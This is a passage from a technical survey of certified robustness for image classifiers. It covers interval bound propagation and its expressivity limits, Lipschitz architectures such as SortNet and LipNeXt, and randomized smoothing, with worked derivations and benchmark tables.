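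De Palma and colleagues studied a weakness of fast adversarial training, which saves time by using an attack with a single gradient step instead of PGD's many steps. This training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, where the network still resists the single-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to about zero. This happens when the loss curves sharply inside the perturbation set, so that one step along the gradient no longer leads to a point with high loss. Interval bounds seemed a promising remedy because networks whose loss is closer to linear also tend to have narrower intervals. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that training with more attack steps lowered the IBP loss, even though that loss was never computed during training.

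Most of these experiments used an 18-layer residual network, which is too deep for MTL-IBP. The intervals widen so much from layer to layer that the weighted sum either explodes or, with a tiny α, reduces to the attack loss alone. De Palma and colleagues used Exp-IBP instead, which multiplies powers of the two losses:

L_Exp-IBP = L_adv^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

Suppose the attack loss is 1 and the IBP loss is 10¹⁰. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a loss of about a billion, while Exp-IBP gives 10. With both methods tuned for certification at 8/255 with short training, Exp-IBP reached almost 20 percent certified accuracy using interval bounds alone, while MTL-IBP stayed near zero.

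When tuned for empirical accuracy, Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in the standard test settings for single-step training. In a few of those settings, it matched or beat adversarial training with a five-step attack, although it used only single-step attacks. De Palma and colleagues got similar benefits from ForwAbs, a substitute for the IBP loss that takes only one extra pass through the network.

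Interval training did better still on shallower networks trained for longer, where plain IBP beat adversarial training with a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10 at large radii. De Palma and colleagues note that a 2018 study had already reported a similar advantage for IBP on fairly shallow networks, for MNIST at radii of 0.3 and 0.4 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In a more recent example, AD-CERT's student scored 94.64 percent under AutoAttack on MNIST at 0.3, while its adversarially trained teacher scored 93.83 percent.

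Tuning was important to these gains. Networks that earlier researchers had tuned for certified accuracy did worse under attack than those De Palma and colleagues tuned for accuracy under attack. Plain IBP's advantage also came from comparing networks of the same modest size, whereas the highest empirical accuracies on CIFAR-10 belong to adversarially trained networks with far more layers.

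## The view that bound-based certification has a ceiling

Certified training makes a network easier to bound, but on CIFAR-10 it has always reduced accuracy. Some researchers suspect that part of this loss is unavoidable because there are accurate and robust classifiers that no network that a given relaxation can certify is able to represent. If they are right, better optimisers and longer running times would close only part of the gap. There are theorems both for and against such a limit.

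### A certifiable approximation always exists

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved the main optimistic result in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which IBP gives the minimum and maximum of f over each box of inputs in the set to within δ. The classical universal approximation theorem is the special case where each box is a single point.

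The choice of network matters because two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) computes the function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. On the interval [0, 2], IBP bounds its output by 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) computes the same function, but IBP gives [−1, 1] before the outer ReLU and [0, 1] after it, which is exact.

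The proof uses the same trick of clipping impossible values. It divides the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice, which outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it. Each network adds up bumps placed on a fine grid of inputs and clips the total at 1, so its IBP bounds stay within [0, 1]. For any input box, IBP is exact on all slices well below the minimum of f over the box or well above its maximum. Only a few slices near the minimum and maximum can add error.

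Suppose a complete verifier finds that a two-class network's smallest margin around some image is 0.3. With δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that another network exists whose interval lower bound on the margin there is at least 0.2, so IBP certifies the image. In this sense, every robust network has a near-copy that the simplest verifier can certify. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find this near-copy, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

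### Three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a limit of interval arithmetic on a dataset of three points. The points −2 and 2 have a negative label and 0 has a positive one, and the sign of the network's output gives the predicted label. The perturbation sets of neighbouring points don't overlap as long as the radius is below 1, and the function 1 − |x| is robust at every such radius. But when a network computes this function as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the interval lower bound around 0 at radius ε is 1 − 2ε, so IBP can certify that point only at radii below 0.5.

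A more carefully designed network can do better, but Mirman and colleagues proved that for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, IBP fails to certify at least one of the three points at some radius below 1. A network that is robust at every radius below 1 must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, because its output is continuous and changes sign there. They showed that if a network has the same output at both ends of an interval, IBP's bounds on some strictly smaller interval already include that output. So at some radius below 1, the bounds for the input 0 include an output of 0, and the certificate fails.

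This does not contradict the 2019 theorem. One network has a positive interval bound at radius 0.99 and another has one at 0.999, but no single network has one at every radius up to 1. Mirman and colleagues go too far in presenting their results as an explanation of the gap between certified and standard accuracy, because the three-point theorem only rules out certificates at radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between differently labelled points. The theorem would matter for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 only if images of different classes were about 16/255 apart.

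Their second theorem also holds for radii further from the limit, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at the even numbers, with alternating labels. For a radius α, no such network lets IBP certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, which is 9 points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1. The network's output has to alternately rise and fall to match the labels, and each change of direction needs a ReLU. A ReLU that switches on at one of these changes stays on at all the points beyond it. The slopes of these ReLUs largely cancel in the output, but their interval widths add up. Making some of them switch on in the other direction only moves this build-up to the other end of the line. A second hidden layer removes the limit on the number of points, because it can clip the sums.

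### Finding the certifiable copy is hard

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the optimistic theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions. It also showed that no one can efficiently construct the network whose existence the theorem guarantees.

Their argument concerns the range of a network whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. Estimating the ends of this range to within ½ is trivial, since one can always answer ½. Guaranteeing anything better is hard, because a network can encode a logical formula so that its output is near 1 when the input satisfies the formula and near 0 otherwise. A close enough estimate of the maximum then shows whether the formula can be satisfied. If there were an efficient way to convert any network into a near-copy with tight interval bounds, a single pass of IBP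 over the whole input box would give the range. Wang and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, estimating the range is strictly harder than NP-complete problems. It stays hard even if the original network is already robust.

This is a worst-case result about converting arbitrary networks, and it requires tight bounds on every box, including the box of all possible images. A developer who trains a classifier from scratch needs positive bounds only on small boxes around real photographs. The theorem rules out a general conversion tool, but it doesn't show how often certified training succeeds.

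### The maximum of two inputs

IBP is the loosest relaxation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines whether tighter ones also have limits, for the functions that ReLU networks compute, which are continuous and piecewise linear. The paper calls a relaxation precise for a network if the relaxation's bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. The table shows whether every function in a class can be computed by at least one network for which the relaxation is precise.

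| Inputs | Relaxation | Increasing or decreasing functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | IBP | yes | no | no |
| One | DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| One | Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| One | Multi-neuron, whole layer at once | yes | yes | yes |
| Two or more | Triangle | no | no | no |

The tighter relaxations give a better upper bound than IBP on the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], IBP bounds each term by 1, so its bound on the sum is 2. The triangle relaxation bounds the terms by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the exact maximum.

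A tighter relaxation is also precise for more of the networks that compute the same function. The simplest network for a convex function of one input has one ReLU at each crease, and each ReLU can open to the left or right. For a function with ten creases and a flat section, this gives 1,024 networks. The triangle is precise for all of them, while DeepPoly with its lower slope fixed at 0 is precise for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore produce better networks, if developers could overcome the optimisation problems behind the paradox of certified training.

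With two inputs, even the triangle fails on a function as simple as max(x, y), which equals y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y each lie in [0, 1], the ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so its upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. The gap arises because the ReLU's input is 0 at that point, but the triangle allows an output of ½.

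Baader and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network for this function avoids the error. The proof has four steps:

1. A finite network has finitely many creases. Around some point on the diagonal x = y, there is therefore a small square in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. Inside that square, one can rewrite the network, however deep it is, in a standard form that contains only ReLUs switching on the diagonal.
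3. One can then merge these ReLUs layer by layer into a single one, and no merger loosens the triangle's bounds.
4. The result has the form b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y). The only choice of weights that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), which has the error shown above.

The failure is surprising because the maximum never falls when an input rises, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range. But the theorem again concerns exact bounds. The 2019 result also holds for relaxations tighter than intervals, so for any δ there is a network that approximates the maximum and has triangle bounds correct to within δ.

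### Relaxing whole layers together

The error in the last example disappears if the relaxation uses y as well as x − y. The tightened relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which gives max(x, y) ≤ 1. k-ReLU would not help here because it groups unstable neurons and this network has only one.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether such relaxations could be exact for every network if computation were free. They considered the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which encloses all the neurons of a layer jointly in the smallest possible convex set. Even this relaxation fails on a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]:

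- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- output = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which the network computes with four more ReLUs

If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either is zero, its term contributes 1. The true minimum is therefore 1. But the first layer can produce (2, 0), at x₁ = x₂ = −1, and (0, 2), at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. The later layers do not receive the original inputs, so they cannot exclude this point, and the lower bound is at most 0.

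Multiplying the output by 1,000 turns the error of 1 into an error of 1,000, so there is no limit to how wrong the bound can be. Relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't help, because one can insert layers that copy u₁ and u₂ until the two halves of the network are too far apart to be relaxed together. Mao and colleagues proved the same limitation for sigmoid and tanh networks.

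They also found two ways to recover exact bounds with multi-neuron relaxations. The first is to rewrite the network, since every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network for which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. Adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs is enough to convert an existing network into such a form. Rewriting cannot achieve this for the triangle relaxation, which is inexact for every network that computes the maximum of two inputs. The second way is to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound each separately, which takes fewer pieces with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones.

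Both methods have drawbacks. The extra ReLUs must be chosen to suit the particular function, and the verifier has to compute joint convex sets whose complexity can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in a group. Dividing the input region is a form of branch and bound, so it can also produce too many cases to check. Complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already use branch and bound, so the barrier affects only their running time.

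### What the theorems leave out

None of the theorems on either side deals specifically with networks of practical size. The 2019 construction needs a grid so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring points. If the margin of a CIFAR-10 classifier changes by more than that within 8/255, the grid needs more than 30 positions for each of the 3,072 pixel values, or over 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ points in total. Much smaller certifiable networks may exist, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one with seven or even seventy layers. Baader and colleagues leave both the necessary size and the difficulty of training to future work. Even if a small certifiable network exists, gradient descent may not find it, as the hBox results showed.

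The impossibility theorems also don't apply directly to the benchmarks. They show that bounds cannot be exact on every box, but a certificate only needs a bound above zero on particular boxes. Since the verifier decides almost every image after AD-CERT training at 8/255, a ceiling there would have to come from training, which sacrifices accuracy to make networks provable. Proving that such a ceiling exists would require a limit on the accuracy of certifiable networks of a given size, which none of the theorems discussed here provides.

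### The cost of certified training in 2023

Experiments can measure the loss directly. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) compares adversarial training with four certified training methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. One of the four, COAP, trains on Wong and Kolter's bounds, which enclose each ReLU between parallel lines. The others are IBP, CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP, which is IBP with a shorter training schedule. All methods used the same type of network on each dataset, such as a small residual network for CIFAR-10.

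They measured accuracy under a strong version of AutoAttack and required no certificate, so the comparison shows how much the training itself reduces robustness, regardless of the verifier. The table gives some of their error rates, converted to accuracies in percent.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Adversarial | COAP | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fast-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
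| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.4 | 67.9 | 19.4 | 88.0 | 85.3 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.0 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.5 | 46.1 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 32.7 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2 | 55.3 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 15.1 |

In the main comparison, the best certified method on CIFAR-10 fell short of adversarial training by up to 15 points in accuracy under attack and up to 25 points in standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the gaps reached 20 and 35 points. The gap was larger under ℓ2 perturbations, where COAP, the tightest of the four relaxations, usually did best. The interval methods probably do worse there because they replace the ℓ2 ball with a much larger box.

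De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for what makes the loss larger, using COAP as the example of certified training. Besides CIFAR-10, they used an artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres, where the task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. They identified three factors:

- **The shape of the perturbation set.** They limited the attacker to k random directions at right angles to one another. As k grows, it becomes more likely that one of them points roughly along the shortest path to the decision boundary. On the spheres, the difference between COAP and adversarial training grew to 45 points under attack, and on CIFAR-10 to 5.
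- **The radius.** Under ℓ2 perturbations, the difference grew steadily with the radius on both datasets.
- **The distance between classes.** Moving the two spheres closer together raised the difference to as much as 35 points under attack.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose one mechanism for all three factors. Each factor makes the task harder, so the decision boundary must have more linear pieces, and more training points lie close to a crease. More neurons are then unstable during training, which loosens the relaxation, and the enclosure crosses the correct boundary even where the real perturbation set does not. Training then simplifies the network more than robustness requires. The number of unstable neurons did rise with each factor, but they acknowledge that they could not test the mechanism in isolation, because changing the number of unstable neurons also changes other things.

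Their own results include exceptions that would not occur if the loss were necessary. On MNIST under ℓ∞, Fast-IBP beat adversarial training at all four radii they tried. Its lead grew from 0.4 points at a radius of 0.1 to 21.7 points at 0.4, the opposite of the trend for COAP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two interval methods also slightly outperformed adversarial training.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap to adversarial training at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best certified method in the 2023 comparison was 4.9 points behind adversarial training, while De Palma's CC-DIST networks are 2.6 points behind an adversarially trained CNN7. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's 31.14 percent is about 3 points below De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, although the two networks come from different laboratories. Much of the gap that De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured at these radii was therefore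 due to the methods available at the time.

The results at 8/255 are less encouraging. The interval methods led there in 2023 only because adversarial training reached 30.2 percent on a small network. Melis and colleagues' certifiable student was about 5 points behind its much stronger teacher. Standard accuracy has improved even more slowly. In 2023, Fast-IBP was about 30 points below adversarial training, and AD-CERT's student is still 20 points below its teacher.

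## The view that a different guarantee is needed

Certified training and tighter verifiers both start from an ordinary network, whose sensitivity to its input is unknown until a verifier bounds it. Some researchers would avoid that step by either building a network whose sensitivity they know in advance or certifying a noisy version of an ordinary one. Both methods can certify networks with hundreds of millions of parameters without bounding individual neurons, but most of the results are for the ℓ2 norm.

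### From margin to radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, with both changes measured in a stated norm. Suppose every class score is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the true class's score falls by at most ε and any other score rises by at most ε. The margin shrinks by at most 2ε, so the label can't change if:

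ε < margin / 2

For the ℓ2 norm, the usual condition is that the whole list of scores, taken as one vector, is 1-Lipschitz. An input change of length ε then moves this vector by a distance of at most ε. If the true class's score falls by a and another score rises by b, a² + b² is at most ε². The sum a + b is largest when a and b both equal ε/√2, which makes it √2·ε. The label can't change if:

ε < margin / √2

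A margin of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.05 under ℓ∞ and about 0.07 under ℓ2. A Lipschitz constant of L instead of 1 divides both radii by L.

Computing this certificate takes one ordinary pass through the network, but designing the network is hard. The Lipschitz product described earlier gives a valid L, which for an ordinary network is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 while ensuring the network can still produce large margins.

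### Distances and sorting under the ℓ∞ norm

An affine layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks built from such layers and ordinary activations fail on very simple tasks.

In one example, inputs have d entries, each 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" if any entry is 1. Inputs with different labels differ by 1 in some entry, so a radius of ½ is possible. Switching any one entry of the all-zero input to 1 changes the label from "no" to "yes". Each first-layer neuron's weights add up to at most 1, so its change, averaged over the d possible switches, is at most 1/d. Later layers can't amplify this, so the average change in each score is also at most 1/d. For at least one switch, the difference between the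 "yes" and "no" scores therefore changes by at most 2/d. This difference must change sign for both inputs to be classified correctly, so their margins add up to at most 2/d. One of them therefore has a margin of at most 1/d and a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). With 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.0006.

An ℓ∞-distance network avoids this limit by replacing the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

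y = (largest value of |xᵢ − wᵢ| over all inputs i) + b

Moving every input by at most ε changes this distance by at most ε, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz for any w. If b and every wᵢ equal −c for a large enough c, the output is the largest input. In the example, the output is 0 when all inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise, which permits the full radius of ½. Zhang and colleagues proved that two layers of such neurons can represent any function of 0-or-1 inputs. The maximum is also the function that no ReLU network can compute with exact triangle bounds.

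SortNet generalises the ℓ∞-distance neuron. It adds a bias to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sums them with weights 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. At ρ = 0 only the largest value counts, so the neuron reduces to the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting at every neuron would make training slow, so during training SortNet drops each value with probability ρ and outputs the largest one left. The second-largest value is the output only if it is kept and the largest is dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ, the same as its weight. Every other value's probability also matches its weight, so the average output equals the weighted sum.

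On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SortNet classified 54.84 percent of unmodified images correctly. It classified 41.50 percent correctly under a 100-step PGD attack, and its margins certified 40.39 percent, leaving 1.11 points undecided. Certifying the whole test set took eight seconds. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained CNN7 teacher scored 41.99 percent under AutoAttack, so SortNet is about as robust as that network, and its robustness is provable. But SortNet's standard accuracy is almost 19 points lower.

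SortNet does worse at smaller radii. Its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 56.94 percent, while AD-CERT reaches 65.08. On TinyImageNet, SortNet certifies 18.18 percent and AD-CERT 28.19. SortNet's CIFAR-10 network has six fully connected layers and no convolutions, which would exploit the relationship between neighbouring pixels. Zhang and colleagues leave convolutional versions to future work.

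### Orthogonal layers and LipNeXt

Under the ℓ2 norm, an affine layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix does not stretch any vector. Many matrices satisfy this by shrinking most vectors, and after several such layers little of the margin is left. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so they meet the condition without this loss.

Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality. Earlier methods computed the matrix from unconstrained parameters using a formula such as the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), where I is the identity matrix and A changes sign when transposed. The matrix inverse makes the Cayley transform slow to compute for wide layers.

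*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation at every step, which keeps it orthogonal. The exact rotation is the matrix exponential of an update Δ, which LipNeXt approximates as I + Δ + Δ²/2 for small updates. In two dimensions, approximating a turn of 0.03 radians this way lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million. Such errors add up over many steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

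LipNeXt has no convolutions either. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Each block therefore shifts some channels by one pixel up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

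The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained without generated images. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Dataset | Parameters | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
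| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues present LipNeXt as evidence that Lipschitz networks keep improving with size. They tested this on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, certified accuracy rose from 22.9 percent at a width of 1,024 to 30.0 percent at 4,096. The wider network has about 16 times as many parameters, so each doubling of parameters added roughly 1.8 points. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 26.2 percent with 32 layers, 26.9 percent with 64 and 26.8 percent with 128.

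On CIFAR-10, the larger network in the table does better at a radius of 36/255 but worse at the two larger radii. Making it even larger without adding data lowered certified accuracy, and Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

LipNeXt's leads over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet are less impressive than they first look. Its lead of about 8 points at radius 1 is over a network with 51 million parameters, a fortieth of LipNeXt's size. At radius 36/255, the LipNeXt paper claims a lead of 3 points, but its own table includes BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network that reached 40.7 percent with generated training images. LipNeXt reached 41.2 percent without such images, which is only half a point higher.

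### Certifying a noisy version of the classifier

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x, labels the result with the original classifier, called the base classifier, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the largest radius that this procedure can guarantee if nothing else is known about the base classifier.

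Suppose the base classifier returns the label "cat" with probability p when the noise is centred on x. An attacker moves the image by δ, which also moves the centre of the noise. "Cat" is still the most frequent label if its probability at x + δ is above ½. The proof looks for the base classifier that makes this probability as low as possible while keeping it at p around x:

1. The worst classifier should say "cat" at the points that become least likely, relative to before, when the noise moves by δ. Those are the points furthest back in the opposite direction.
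2. It therefore says "cat" everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and never on the other side.
3. For the "cat" side to have probability p around x, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. Moving by δ brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by the length of δ. "Cat" keeps a probability above ½ until the centre reaches the boundary.

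The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 give Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33 and a radius of 1.16. If the second most likely label has probability q, the more general radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The simpler formula, σΦ⁻¹(p), comes from cautiously assuming that q = 1 − p.

The formula does not depend on the base classifier's depth or number of neurons, so smoothing scales to networks that no bound-based verifier can handle. Smoothing is also closely related to the Lipschitz approach. Cohen and colleagues cite later work showing that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier.

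### The sampling ceiling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues classify n noisy copies of the image and use the counts to calculate a lower confidence bound on p, which is wrong with probability at most α. The certificate is therefore statistical, and with α = 0.001 it has at most a one in a thousand chance of being false.

Sampling also limits the certified radius, even for a perfectly robust classifier. If all n copies get the same label, the best lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, so no image can receive a radius above 3.81σ, which is 1.91 for σ = 0.5. Raising this limit to 5σ would take about 24 million samples per image.

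More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the standard accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 57 percent at 0.5 and 44 percent at 1.0.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer samples. With 100 samples, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close.

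Hu and colleagues object that even a failure rate of 0.1 percent is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. Whether 0.1 percent is too high depends on the application, but they overstate the number of extra samples needed. The ceiling depends on the logarithm of the failure probability α, so doubling the number of samples is enough to cut α from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same ceiling. With the number of samples fixed at 100,000, the same cut lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

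### Removing the noise first

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoising network in front of a standard classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the certificate stays valid even if the denoiser works badly.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so they are already trained to denoise. For a given σ, the method selects the step with the matching noise level and uses the model to estimate the clean image in one pass. Running the remaining steps lowered accuracy, probably because each step adds fresh noise and the model has to make up the missing detail. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found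 that extra denoising steps lowered standard accuracy on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, without training either. The table shows certified accuracy in percent. The middle row shows the best result they list at each radius for earlier smoothing methods that specially train the base classifier.

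| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best earlier smoothing | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The diffusion model brings large gains at the two smallest radii and none at 1.5 or above. At radius 1, the 54.3 percent is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4 percent, although the classifier was trained on extra data and the guarantee is only statistical.

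Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They observe that the denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly, so its output equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. A standard classifier is not trained on images with this residual error. They therefore search for noise that makes the residual error as misleading as possible to the classifier, and train the classifier on the resulting images.

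Certification takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor at a batch size of 32. One certificate takes more than four hours if that latency applies to each copy, or about eight minutes if it applies to a whole batch. On CIFAR-10, their system classifies 825 copies per second, so the 100,000 copies needed for one certificate take about two minutes.

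### Why ℓ2 certificates do not close the ℓ∞ gap

The 37.87-point gap on CIFAR-10 is for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by that amount gives an ℓ2 distance of:

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74

The smallest ℓ2 radius at which Lipschitz networks are usually tested is 36/255, or about 0.14. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius 12 times as large to cover every change allowed within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

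In the other direction, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. The largest CIFAR-10 radius reported for LipNeXt, 108/255, guarantees 1.95/255. Hu and colleagues reached 55.8 percent certified accuracy at that radius with 512 million parameters and generated training images, while AD-CERT reaches 65.08 percent at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 with a seven-layer network.

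Smoothing has the same problem. To certify a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.5, the base classifier must label 99.975 percent of the noisy copies correctly. With σ = 1 it needs only 96 percent, but the noise's standard deviation then equals the full range from black to white. The best method in Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison certifies 39.8 percent accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so converting any of these methods' ℓ2 guarantees to ℓ∞ cannot match SortNet's 40.39 percent at 8/255.

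A classifier may be robust in the whole ℓ∞ box even if the conversion fails, because the conversion requires robustness in the whole ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. That ball touches the corners of the box but also contains many changes outside it, such as turning one white pixel black. Noise with a different distribution might fit the box better, but Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that smoothing can't certify ℓ∞ radii much above the order of 1/√d for images with d pixel values.

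Smoothing does well at small ℓ∞ radii on large images. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. The best earlier smoothing method certifies 30.4 percent of images at 2.0, and therefore at least that share at 1.52. De Palma's bound-based networks certified 14.12 percent at 1/255, on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The two tests use different image sizes, and De Palma's certificates are deterministic, but bound-based certification has no clear lead here. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius on full-size images is 12.2, and the sampling ceiling alone would require a σ of at least 3.2.

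### The gap that remains for smoothed classifiers

Smoothed classifiers also withstand attacks beyond their certified radii. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow this gap between certified and empirical robustness in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*.

The first uses more information about the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that can be certified from p alone, because the base classifier might be the worst case in the proof, which switches labels at a flat boundary. A real network that outputs probabilities may change more gradually. Suppose its probability for "cat" is L-Lipschitz with L = 0.2 and averages 0.99 over the noise. Moving the image by δ lowers the average by at most 0.2 times the length of δ, so the average stays above ½ up to a distance of 2.45. With σ = 0.5, the formula based on p alone gives a radius of 1.16.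 Delattre and colleagues derive a certified radius that uses the Lipschitz constant.

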